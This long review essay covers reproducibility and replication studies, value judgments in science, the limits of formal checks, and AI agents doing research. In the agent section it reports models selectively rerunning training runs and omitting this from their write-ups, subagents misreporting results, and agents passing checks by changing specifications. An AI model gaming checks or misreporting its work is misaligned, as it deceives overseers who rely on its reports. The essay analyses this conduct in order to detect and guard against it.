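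The immigration study led to a dispute of this kind. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the data and reported that the researchers' politics had mattered after all. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it increased support for social policies, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse. The two camps' raw average estimates were close, at 0.014 and −0.019 on a standardised scale. After adjustments, chiefly for the researchers' academic disciplines, the gap grew to 0.085. Five decisions about how to design the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between the camps.

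Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reran the analysis and got the same numbers. But they argued that a coding error had excluded four teams whose results contradicted the finding, and that the effect was no longer significant once those teams were included. They also found that the effect disappeared with the 2022 paper's specification. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, rejected the criticism. The finding is therefore reproducible, but its robustness is disputed. Rerunning the code can't settle whether excluding the four teams was an error, because that depends on what the variable was meant to record.

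### Three senses of "significant"

*Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele, 2023) points out how similar the immigration estimates were. Ninety per cent lay between −0.037 and 0.037, meaning that a one-unit rise in immigration was associated with a change in public support, in either direction, of less than 4% of a standard deviation. The usual benchmark for a "small" effect is more than five times as large. The survey had tens of thousands of responses, enough for even a tiny effect to be statistically significant.

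Statistical significance means that the data would be surprising if there were no effect, while practical significance means that the effect is large enough to matter to someone. The formula for sample size shows that a result can have one without the other. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 0.2 units when the standard deviation among patients is 10, so the effect size d is 0.02. A trial with 39,200 patients in each group has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, though no patient would notice the benefit. A trial with four patients per group would probably not reach statistical significance even if the drug lowered blood pressure by 10 units.

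A program can check for practical significance once someone states the smallest effect that matters. That figure depends on the use, since a drug's effect might be too small to help one patient noticeably but still prevent many strokes if millions of people took it. The immigration teams had not agreed on a figure, and Mathur and colleagues found that the teams' conclusions closely matched whether their estimates were statistically significant. Much of the apparent conflict was therefore between teams whose estimates were all close to zero.

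A result is scientifically significant if it changes what researchers believe or work on. This has little to do with the size of the effect. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The discrepancy is about a hundredth of a degree per century and has no practical importance, but it became some of the earliest evidence for general relativity, which accounts for it.

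Mathematics has the cleanest data for measuring scientific importance by machine, because a program can count how many theorems in Mathlib depend on a given result. But this count would rank a + 0 = a far above Fermat's Last Theorem, which few other theorems depend on. A better formula might give more weight to results that are surprising or difficult, or that connect distant fields. Its designer would have to decide how much weight to give each quality, and mathematicians who disagreed about the weights would rank results differently.

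### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the decision to accept a hypothesis depends on ethics as well as evidence. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner saw choosing a significance threshold as the same kind of decision, because it sets how much risk of error to accept.

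Decision theory makes the argument exact. Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, L₁ the loss from accepting it if it is false, and L₂ the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Accepting it has the smaller expected loss if

(1 − p) × L₁ < p × L₂, which means that p > L₁/(L₁ + L₂).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, any probability above one half is enough to justify acceptance. If a false acceptance is 999 times as bad as a false rejection, the probability has to exceed 0.999. Lean can verify this rule, but someone has to supply the losses L₁ and L₂.

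In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. Suppose its probability is 0.98. A vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys might consider a false acceptance nine times as bad as a false rejection, and so would accept the hypothesis only if its probability were above 0.9. A doctor who wants to vaccinate children might require 0.999. On the same evidence, the vet should accept the hypothesis and the doctor should reject it, so a scientist who announces a single verdict will mislead one of them. Applying the doctor's standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet. Jeffrey wanted the scientist to report the probability of 0.98 and leave the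 decision to the people who will use the vaccine.

Jeffrey's proposal that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting them suits formal checking well. A machine could check the probability calculation, and all the value judgments would come afterwards. Rudner had anticipated this proposal. He argued that reporting a probability of 0.98 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98, so the scientist still has to judge whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than other hypotheses, but he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. He also admitted that his view looks nothing like ordinary science. Physics textbooks, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

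Rudner's answer is not conclusive, because people can report their best estimate of a probability without treating it as settled. It is more convincing when applied to the work that produces the estimate. The philosopher Heather Douglas gives the example of studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer in rats. Before anyone can calculate a probability, a pathologist has to classify each tissue sample, and some samples are borderline. Dioxin looks more dangerous if the pathologist classifies those samples as cancerous rather than healthy.

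A defender of Jeffrey can say the pathologist should report the results both ways. That works for one doubtful choice, but 20 yes-or-no choices produce more than a million combinations, and the immigration study identified 166 decisions. Scientists have to settle most such choices themselves, and how much care each one deserves depends partly on the consequences of getting it wrong.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç still think that social values should stay out of the process. They argue that a result that passes a significance threshold counts as one piece of evidence, and that establishing a scientific claim takes support from several kinds of study. In their view, research can eventually settle disagreements about evidence, but disagreements about social values would prevent a consensus. Some thresholds seem to reflect the needs of research alone. To announce a new particle, physicists usually require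 a result that chance would produce about once in 3.5 million trials, although a false alarm would harm nobody outside physics. The argument is strongest for questions that can wait. A regulator who has to approve or refuse a drug this year can't wait for a consensus, and both choices carry a risk for patients.

A scientist who reviews premises in Medvedev and colleagues' system must accept or reject each one, which is the position Rudner described. The premise that a container stores no heat is harmless when the question is about coffee, but an engineer who has to know how fast a reactor cools should reject it. The reviewer could instead follow Jeffrey and give each premise a probability. If a proof has ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the premises may not be independent, the strongest lower bound Lean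 can prove for that chance is 50%.

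## How many errors in published research formal checks would remove

How much formal checks would improve the scientific literature depends on which mistakes researchers make. Four large studies published in *Nature* in April 2026 give the best evidence so far. Three came from SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part and drew their claims from 3,900 social and behavioural science papers published between 2009 and 2018.

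SCORE put published claims through three tests:

| Test | Data | Analysis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same | Same | 74% of 143 papers passed, at least approximately |
| Robustness | Same | Another reasonable one | 74% of 504 reanalyses reached the original conclusion |
| Replicability | New | Same question, similar method | 49% of 164 papers passed |

A formal check can directly test whether a program produces the published number from the data file. It has little bearing on robustness, since two defensible, error-free analyses can still disagree. It has no bearing on replicability, which depends on people and events outside the file.

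### Rerunning published analyses

*Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences* (Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 600 papers from 62 journals. Data were available for only 24% of them. For another 38 papers, the team obtained the underlying sources, such as census records, from which analysts could try to rebuild the dataset. The team tested 143 papers in all. About 54% of these reproduced exactly, and 74% reproduced at least approximately, with effects within 15% or p-values within 0.05 of the original.

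The other 26% doesn't measure how often authors made mistakes. When the original data and code were both available, 91% of papers reproduced at least approximately. When analysts had to rebuild the dataset from a source such as census data, only 38% did. This gap is more likely due to papers leaving out steps, and analysts guessing them differently, than to authors making that many more mistakes. Miske and colleagues also list software changes and the analysts' own errors as reasons a correct result may fail to reproduce.

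Most authors in the sample had not supplied anything the analysts could rerun. The analysts confirmed 105 of the 600 papers (17.5%) at least approximately. A perfect checking tool would not have raised that figure much, because it would also have had nothing to check for most papers. However, the proportion of the 62 journals that require authors to share data rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in mid-2025, and the proportion that test reproducibility themselves before publication rose from 3% to 19%.

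### Coding errors

Rerunning a faulty program reproduces the fault, as with the misplaced `>` in the pilot trial's script. Someone has to read the code to find out how common such faults are.

*Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports checks on 110 articles from 2022 and 2023 in 12 leading journals, all of which require authors to share their data and code. Small teams of researchers each took an article in their own subfield, reran the analysis, looked for errors and tried alternatives. They could reproduce the published results 85% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, part of the data or code was missing, or the code didn't run or gave inconsistent results.

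The teams found coding errors in about 25% of the studies. The serious errors included large numbers of duplicated observations, a treatment variable mislabeled for many or all observations, and a statistical model different from the one in the article. Nine of the 12 journals arrange for someone to run the code before publication, but the journals' data editors confirm that the output resembles what the article reports and do not look for coding errors.

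A formal check could have caught only some of these errors. A program that uses the wrong model violates its specification if someone wrote the specification from the article rather than from the code. Duplicated rows violate a specification only if it requires each person to appear once. The wrong label is the hardest to catch. If the mistake happened before the authors saved the data file, the check accepts the file as a premise, and the program may process it correctly.

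The 25% figure probably undercounts coding errors. Many authors shared only a cleaned dataset, so the teams couldn't see how those authors had cleaned the data. In 23 cases a team also rewrote the analysis in different software. Brodeur and colleagues report major differences from the original in three of these cases and minor differences in ten.

However, 25% is too high as a count of wrong conclusions. Suppose a trial has 63 patients in each group, and a programmer accidentally loads the data file twice. The program then treats the trial as having 126 patients per group, and the standard error shrinks by a factor of about 1.4. The table shows the difference between the groups, measured in standard errors. A difference above 1.96 is significant.

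| Difference between the groups | Correct data | Every row duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 2.81 | 3.97 |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 1.40 | 1.98 |

The same bug changes the conclusion in the second row but not in the first. Brodeur and colleagues likewise found that some of the errors they identified did not affect the conclusions. Even after the teams had corrected errors and tried other methods, only three studies lost all their significant results.

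### Other analyses of the same data

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) come close to separating the effects of analysts' choices from those of errors. They chose 100 studies and excluded any that had failed a reproduction test. For each study, at least five analysts received the data, the paper and one claim, which they tested in the way they thought best.

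Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% supported the original claim, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. Only 34% of the estimates were within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect size, and 57% were within 0.20.

All the analysts agreed with the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. If each analyst had independently had a 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all have agreed on only about 22, so some claims drew more disagreement than others. Agreement was higher for experiments than for observational studies, perhaps because an experimenter who controls the conditions leaves the analyst fewer decisions.

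Other experts reviewed a subset of the reanalyses, and Aczel and colleagues found no sign that poor statistical practice explained the variation, though the analysts may still have made mistakes. Aczel and colleagues also doubt that preregistration would reduce the variation much, because committing to one plan does not show that other plans would give the same answer.

Brodeur and colleagues got a similar figure in their newer sample. When their teams changed the analysis, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction. That share was lowest, at 45%, when teams changed how the outcome was coded. More experienced teams found less robustness, so the overall figure would probably have been lower than 72% if every team had been as experienced as they were.

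### New data

Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested 274 claims from 164 papers on data that the original studies had not used. Some teams ran new experiments or surveys, and others used existing datasets. The replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 55.1% of the claims. The figure was 49.3% when each paper, rather than each claim, was given equal weight.

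Small samples do not explain this, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. But the effects were smaller, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. This means the variables shared about 1% of their variation, down from about 6%.

Original studies can exaggerate effects even when their code has no errors. Researchers test many hypotheses, most of them with too few participants, and journals prefer significant results, so chance favoured the hypothesis in a disproportionate number of published studies. In Sargsyan's simulation, many discoveries at the usual significance threshold were false even though the computer ran every test correctly.

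A failed replication does not prove that the original claim was wrong. Tyner and colleagues ask how someone today should repeat an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. That person could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, and each choice assumes something about why the original effect occurred. The replication rate also depends on what counts as success. The team applied 13 criteria that other researchers had proposed, and the share of papers that replicated ranged from 29% to 75%.

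Nor does a successful replication prove a claim right. If two studies use the same faulty questionnaire, they may agree because of the fault.

The SCORE data give little support for the idea that reproducible papers are usually also replicable. If they were, readers could treat passing a formal check as a sign of general quality, and the checks would be more useful than their direct effect suggests. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, which combines the programme's results, reports correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three measures. Economics had one of the highest rates of reproducibility (70%) and the lowest rate of replicability (43%), while education had the lowest reproducibility (25%) and the highest replicability (63%). The estimates for single fields are very uncertain, so the ranking may change, but reproducibility is clearly a poor substitute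 for replicability.

These numbers give a rough upper limit on the share of failed replications that formal checks could prevent. About 51 of every 100 papers in Tyner and colleagues' sample failed to replicate. Suppose a quarter of the papers contained a coding error, the same rate as in the newer economics and political science articles. Even if every error had ruined its paper's conclusion and a formal check could have caught them all, coding errors would account for at most 25 of those 51 failures, or about half. Since many coding errors are harmless and formal checks would miss some of the others, the real share must be well below half.

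### The basic calculation

A simple model shows how errors that a check can find combine with errors that it can't. Suppose that 30% of results contain a formal error, such as a bug that changes the conclusion, and that 30% contain an error of design or interpretation. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that a result with one is no more likely than any other to have the other. Out of 100 results, there would be:

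| | Design and interpretation correct | Error of design or interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **No formal error** | 49 | 21 |
| **Formal error** | 21 | 9 |

Only the 49 results with no error of either type are sound. A perfect formal check rejects the 30 in the bottom row and passes the other 70, including all 49 sound ones. This raises the share of sound results from 49% to 70%, and no improvement to the checker can raise it further.

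If a fraction f of results has a formal error and a fraction d has an error of design or interpretation, the share of sound results is (1 − f)(1 − d). A perfect formal check would raise that share to 1 − d. If f is 10% and d is 50%, the share would rise from 45% to 50%. If f is 50% and d is 10%, it would rise from 45% to 90%.

An imperfect check helps less. In the original example, a tool that caught 80% of the formal errors would pass 76 results, of which 49 (64%) would be sound.

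This estimate depends on the assumption that formal errors and design errors are independent. They may not be, since a careless team may both write bad code and design bad studies. If 20 of the 30 results with a formal error also had a design error, 60 of the 100 results would be sound before the check, and those 60 would make up 86% of the 70 that passed. If no result had both errors, only 40 would be sound, or 57% of those that passed. The weak correlations in SCORE suggest that independence is a reasonable first guess, but they are correlations between test outcomes, not between the underlying errors.

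If authors repair their code instead of giving up on the paper, all 100 results pass and 70 of them are sound, whether or not the errors were independent. Authors would probably do this if journals made a formal check compulsory, and a pass would then no longer be evidence that they had been careful.

Both 30% rates are round numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and nobody has measured either one. The 25% of studies with coding errors includes some with harmless errors and omits those whose errors went unnoticed. The 51% of papers that failed to replicate includes some with correct claims that failed because of chance or different circumstances. Research by AI agents may have quite different rates.

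### Other fields

Formal errors have plenty of opportunity to occur in social science research. SCORE covered only quantitative studies of people and their institutions, and its replications covered only positive results that rested on statistical inference. In a biology laboratory, much more can go wrong before anyone starts analyzing the data.

Retractions give some idea of how many errors formal checks would remove. *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (Fang, Steen and Casadevall, 2012) examined 2,047 retracted articles in biomedicine and the life sciences. It attributed 67% to misconduct, which included fraud, duplicate publication and plagiarism, and 21% to honest error. A follow-up by the same researchers, *Sources of error in the retracted scientific literature* (2014), sorted 423 retractions for honest error by cause. Laboratory errors, such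 as contaminated samples, made up more than half, and errors of analysis about a fifth. Errors of analysis therefore caused roughly 4% of retractions.

That 4% understates how often biologists make errors of analysis, because a journal can correct a paper instead of retracting it when a mistake in the code does not invalidate it. Flawed designs are also rare among the reasons for retraction, since editors seldom retract a paper just because its control group was badly chosen. But the figures do show that a formal check on the analysis would not catch many of the worst failures in biomedicine.

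The formula gives very different values for different fields. If 5% of results in a hypothetical laboratory science have a formal error and 50% have a flaw in the materials, the design or the interpretation, a perfect check would raise the share of sound results from 47.5% to 50%. If 20% of proofs in a hypothetical branch of mathematics contain an error and 1% of the formal statements are not what their authors meant, the same check would raise the share from about 79% to 99%.

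## Research carried out by AI agents

The error rates in the last section come from research by people. AI agents, meaning language models that plan a project, write and run the code, and draft the paper, could make different kinds of errors. They can rerun an analysis hundreds of times, which should reduce formal errors. But they sometimes invent numbers, which people rarely do by accident.

### Where agents go wrong

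The evidence so far suggests that agents, like people, make many of their worst mistakes where no formal check applies. *FARS* (2026) describes an automated research system. Human reviewers compared the system's papers with the code, logs and raw outputs behind them. Of the 282 reviews, 22.7% mentioned a flaw in the experimental design, the most common problem, and only seven (2.5%) mentioned a mathematical or logical error. The reviewers also found numbers they couldn't trace to any output and references to papers that don't exist, but a program could detect many of these problems.

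*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) tests whether agents can design their own experiments, using 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The agent describes an experiment in words, and a second AI system returns readings taken from the records or from programs fitted to them. The agent's report gets a score out of 100, based on what the laboratory later found. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0, while a route that experts extracted from the records averaged 97.8.

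Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored zero in 16 runs on tasks that needed experiments. Twelve of these failures came from a bad experimental decision, and in seven of them the model accepted an explanation without testing it against the alternatives. In one task, a test for sugar in oysters gave readings about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample. A formal check on the calculations would not have exposed the fault, because the readings were wrong.

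*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest breakdown by type of statement. The Kosmos system takes a dataset and a broad question, runs for up to 12 hours and writes scientific reports. Scientists judged 102 statements from three reports. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
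| Published literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

The sample included only 19 statements of synthesis, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 77%. The figure for data analysis doesn't measure only formal errors, because the scientists did not see Kosmos's code and marked a statement wrong if their own analysis gave a different result. Some of the eight failures may therefore reflect differences between two defensible analyses, as in the immigration study.

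In one project, Kosmos calculated correctly but drew too strong a conclusion. The data came from the brains of mice whose body temperature had fallen, which protects the brain from injury. Kosmos's estimates of how 15 chemicals had changed matched those of the original researchers almost perfectly. Kosmos concluded that the cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, and ruled out their making new ones from scratch. But Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset recorded only the amount of each chemical, while the question was about how fast cells produce them.

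### Two tests of original research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers. One paper was about controlling a language model's persona, and the other about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

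The agents did all the engineering: they repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. This surprised the researchers' collaborators. Of the 11 who answered the question, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Rerunning the code would confirm every number in that paper but would not reveal the faulty inference.

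The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to start again, but instead they added caveats and narrowed their claims. Both still had more than half of their model budget left when they finished.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. When they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software, most of the failures recurred.

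The research group Epoch AI ran a different test, which measured success numerically. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better way to train a language model. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

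On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared the methods at similar training times, the part of Sol's gain that fell within the rules was 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

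Reporting only the best of several training runs is a form of p-hacking. If a method has no effect and the score of a single run typically varies by about one point by chance, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Recomputing the scores would not reveal the problem, because all ten are correct.

Newer models did better, but their training data probably included the paper on the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several negative experiments. Neither model fully solved the task.

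Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant attempt to game the evaluation. Their agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. Subagents, to which the main agent delegated work, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case. The two studies mostly used different models, so comparing them doesn't establish why the agents behaved differently. But only Epoch's agents had a score they could raise by rerunning the same thing.

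### The selection effect

An agent that gets a reward whenever its work passes a check can deal with an error by repairing it or by changing what the check tests. The fast programs for QR factorisation are an example of the second, because they included special code for the kinds of matrix in the contest's tests.

Which of the two happens more often depends on how hard the repair is. Suppose an agent keeps trying until something passes, and each attempt has a 1% chance of passing through a changed specification that nobody notices:

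| Chance of a real repair per attempt | Share of passing results with a changed specification |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |
| 0 (the claim is false) | 100% |

Formally checking AI agents' research creates a selection effect, even when no agent intends to deceive. A check accepts any result that passes, including results that pass without the agent having done the intended work. The harder that work is, the larger the share of accepted results that were produced without it.

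The model in the last section can include this effect. There, 30% of results had a formal error, and an independent 30% had an error of design or interpretation. Now suppose that agents repair half of the formal errors and get the other half through with a changed specification, as in the second row of the table. Out of 100 results, all of which pass:

| | Design and interpretation correct | Error of design or interpretation |
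|---|---|---|
| **No formal error** | 49 | 21 |
| **Formal error repaired** | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| **Specification changed** | 10.5 | 4.5 |

The sound results are the 49 that were right from the start and the 10.5 that needed only a repair. That makes 59.5%, compared with 70% if the agents had repaired every formal error and 49% if nobody had checked anything. (The calculation counts a result as unsound if its specification changed, because nothing then supports the original claim, even if it happens to be true.)

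A check that simply rejected every formal error would pass 49 sound results and 21 unsound ones. Here, 59.5 sound results and 40.5 unsound ones pass. Readers get about ten more sound results, but also nearly twice as many unsound ones, all of which carry a certificate.

If agents repair a fraction r of the formal errors, the share of sound results is (1 − f(1 − r))(1 − d), where f is the rate of formal errors and d is the rate of the other kind. Nobody has measured r for research agents, but it probably varies a great deal because it depends on who controls the specification. When a trusted person writes the theorem in a separate file, as the comparator tool for Lean requires, an agent can't pass the check by weakening the theorem. For experiments, the equivalent is a log that records every run and that the agent can't edit. Epoch's researchers found the reruns because they could read the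 transcripts.

Such records also help auditors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a study by Luo and colleagues of hidden flaws in the methods of AI-written research. Audits of the manuscript alone were right 53.7% of the time on a balanced set of cases, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy rose to 81.5% with the records of how the system had done the work.

### What formal checks still contribute

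The selection effect is a reason to guard the specification, but it does little to weaken the case for formal checks, which is in some ways stronger for agents than for people. Most authors in the SCORE sample had supplied nothing to rerun. An agent's computational work is digital from the start, and whoever runs the agent can require the code, data and a full log with every paper.

Agents also make many errors that rerunning would expose. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an evaluation by Beel and colleagues of an earlier automated system, which found wrong or invented numbers in four of the system's seven manuscripts. A program can compare every number in a manuscript with the output of the code, and checking a thousand papers this way takes little more human effort than checking one. No group of referees could keep up with output on the scale of OpenAI's mathematics release.

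Referees would then have more time for questions that need their judgment. They don't check everything now. As Kirgis and colleagues note, the conference that received the two original papers tells reviewers to examine the core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. The Moscow chemists' system already lets a scientist concentrate on the premises.

Reviewers based on language models can do some of the remaining work, but they give no guarantee. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Litvak did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

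Formal checks can be good at finding omissions if someone has listed what must be present. Why3-py rejected the meta-analysis of the three drug studies because the analyst had said nothing about publication bias. A proof fails when a premise is missing, so finding the gap doesn't depend on a language model detecting it while reading the paper.

The third argument for formal checks is that they can help train models. Developers can let a model attempt many problems, check each answer automatically and adjust the model to make successful attempts more likely. Cornelio and colleagues give the example of AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained by trial and error on a million informal problems that its developers had translated into Lean. It reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

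Outside mathematics, the training signal is weaker. Automatic tests usually cover only the final answer, and Cornelio and colleagues cite work in which models reached correct answers through incorrect steps. They also cite a finding that some models improved on benchmarks even when the rewards were random, so a higher score doesn't prove a model learned from the checks. Lean catches incorrect steps because its kernel checks every step. But Cornelio and colleagues don't think this approach can extend to science in general, which lacks agreed axioms.

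Developers could instead use AI reviewers as the training signal, since reviewers can comment on design and interpretation. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this because the AI reviewers' criticisms resembled the experts'. But both papers were bad, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper. Training against such reviewers would also risk the selection effect. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* reports that Jiang and colleagues got AI reviewers to accept as many as 82% of fabricated papers in some set-ups.

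### Held-out data, replication and laboratory tests

Errors that formal checks miss have to be caught with evidence that the agent could not have influenced. The quickest source is held-out data, which the researcher keeps from the agent and uses only to test the finished result. In the example of the ten training runs, a fresh run of the winning method would on average lose all 1.5 points, because they came from luck.

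Wan and Zhu tested their simulated laboratories by hiding some of the recorded measurements for three tasks, rebuilding the programs without them and comparing the predictions with the hidden readings. The median error was 0.74% for conditions between the recorded ones and 2.47% for conditions outside their range. The test shows that the programs did not merely memorise the records, but it can't reveal a faulty instrument, because the same instrument produced the hidden readings.

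Independent replication requires another team to collect new data with other equipment. Kosmos confirmed that the mouse brain result was reproducible when its analysis matched the original, but replicating the result would require new mice. The second team also has to think independently. Ten copies of one model may all accept the same untested explanation, so their agreement is weak evidence. Using different models helps more, since Litvak found that the errors they notice overlap only partly.

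Checking takes time even when it requires no new data. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to complete an analysis. An average Kosmos run includes 1,500 papers and 166 analyses, so an expert would need about 707 hours, or four months of full-time work, to redo what the system does in at most 12 hours. Kosmos would not be worth using if every run needed that much checking, so scientists have to check a sample of statements, as Mitchener and colleagues did, or only those on which a decision depends.

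Laboratory tests are slower still, as Google's Co-Scientist shows. The system, described by its developers in *Nature* in 2026, generates and ranks hypotheses but, as Mitchener and colleagues note, doesn't perform or analyse experiments. One of the three drugs it proposed for liver scarring failed when tested on liver cells. The failure couldn't have been proved in advance, because no accepted axioms imply what a given drug will do to a liver cell. The other two drugs succeeded in the cell test, but finding out whether they help patients would take clinical trials, which usually last years.

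In another test, Co-Scientist took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation after about a decade of work, which they had not yet published, though the system had one of their earlier papers to work from. Its answer was immediately convincing only because the group had already done the experiments. A new hypothesis would still need to be tested, and faster computers do little to speed up the experiments. A laboratory that can run five two-week experiments at a time needs 40 weeks to test 100 hypotheses, however quickly an AI system produces them.

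## AI-driven alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A leading plan for aligning systems far more capable than people is to have AI agents do a growing share of this research. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone could detect errors in the agents' work.

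Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks have clear criteria for success, so experts reliably agree on whether a proof is valid or a program works. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, but some are still easy to supervise. For example, almost anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, though it is hard to write down an exact rule. Others are hard to supervise because human judgment about them is systematically flawed. They think alignment research is full of these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, but it also includes theorems and experiments with a score that a program can compute.

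### A theorem about debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that judging the debate would be easier than answering the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a theorem about how much human judgment such a debate needs.

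One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. System A carries out the review step by step and records its reasons. When a step calls for human judgment, such as whether a study has a clear flaw in its methods, A predicts what people would say. It might predict a 3/4 chance that a person would find a flaw in a certain study. System B looks for a bad step to challenge, and human raters judge only the step it challenges. If B challenges this prediction, A wins if close to three quarters of the raters find a flaw, and otherwise B wins.

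According to the theorem, if the correct answer is yes, an honest A convinces the judge with probability at least 3/5, whatever B does. If the correct answer is no, an honest B limits A's chance of success to 2/5. Repeating the debate 101 times and taking the majority verdict would cut the chance of error from 40% to about 2%. The honest side needs only moderate computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

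The number of human judgments needed depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in those judgments, and not on the number of steps in the task. If the probability of each judgment shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than K × ε. Suppose a plan asks 1,000 questions and gives the answer yes only if a person would say yes to all of them. If each yes becomes 99.9% likely instead of certain, the chance of a final yes falls from 100% to about 37%, so K is at least 632. The number of judgments grows with K², so this plan needs about 400,000 times as many as a plan with K = 1.

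Even with K = 1, the paper's constants require about 20 million samples of the disputed judgment. The theorem is about how this number grows, and a practical version would need far smaller constants.

The theorem treats human judgment as an oracle, a source of answers that the proof uses but cannot check. It shows that debate gives the answer people would have reached by checking every step, so if people systematically overlook a certain kind of flaw, debate will not catch it either. The theorem also assumes that both systems can predict human judgments accurately and that a person with enough time could check the whole argument. It shows that an honest strategy can win, but not that training will produce a system that uses it.

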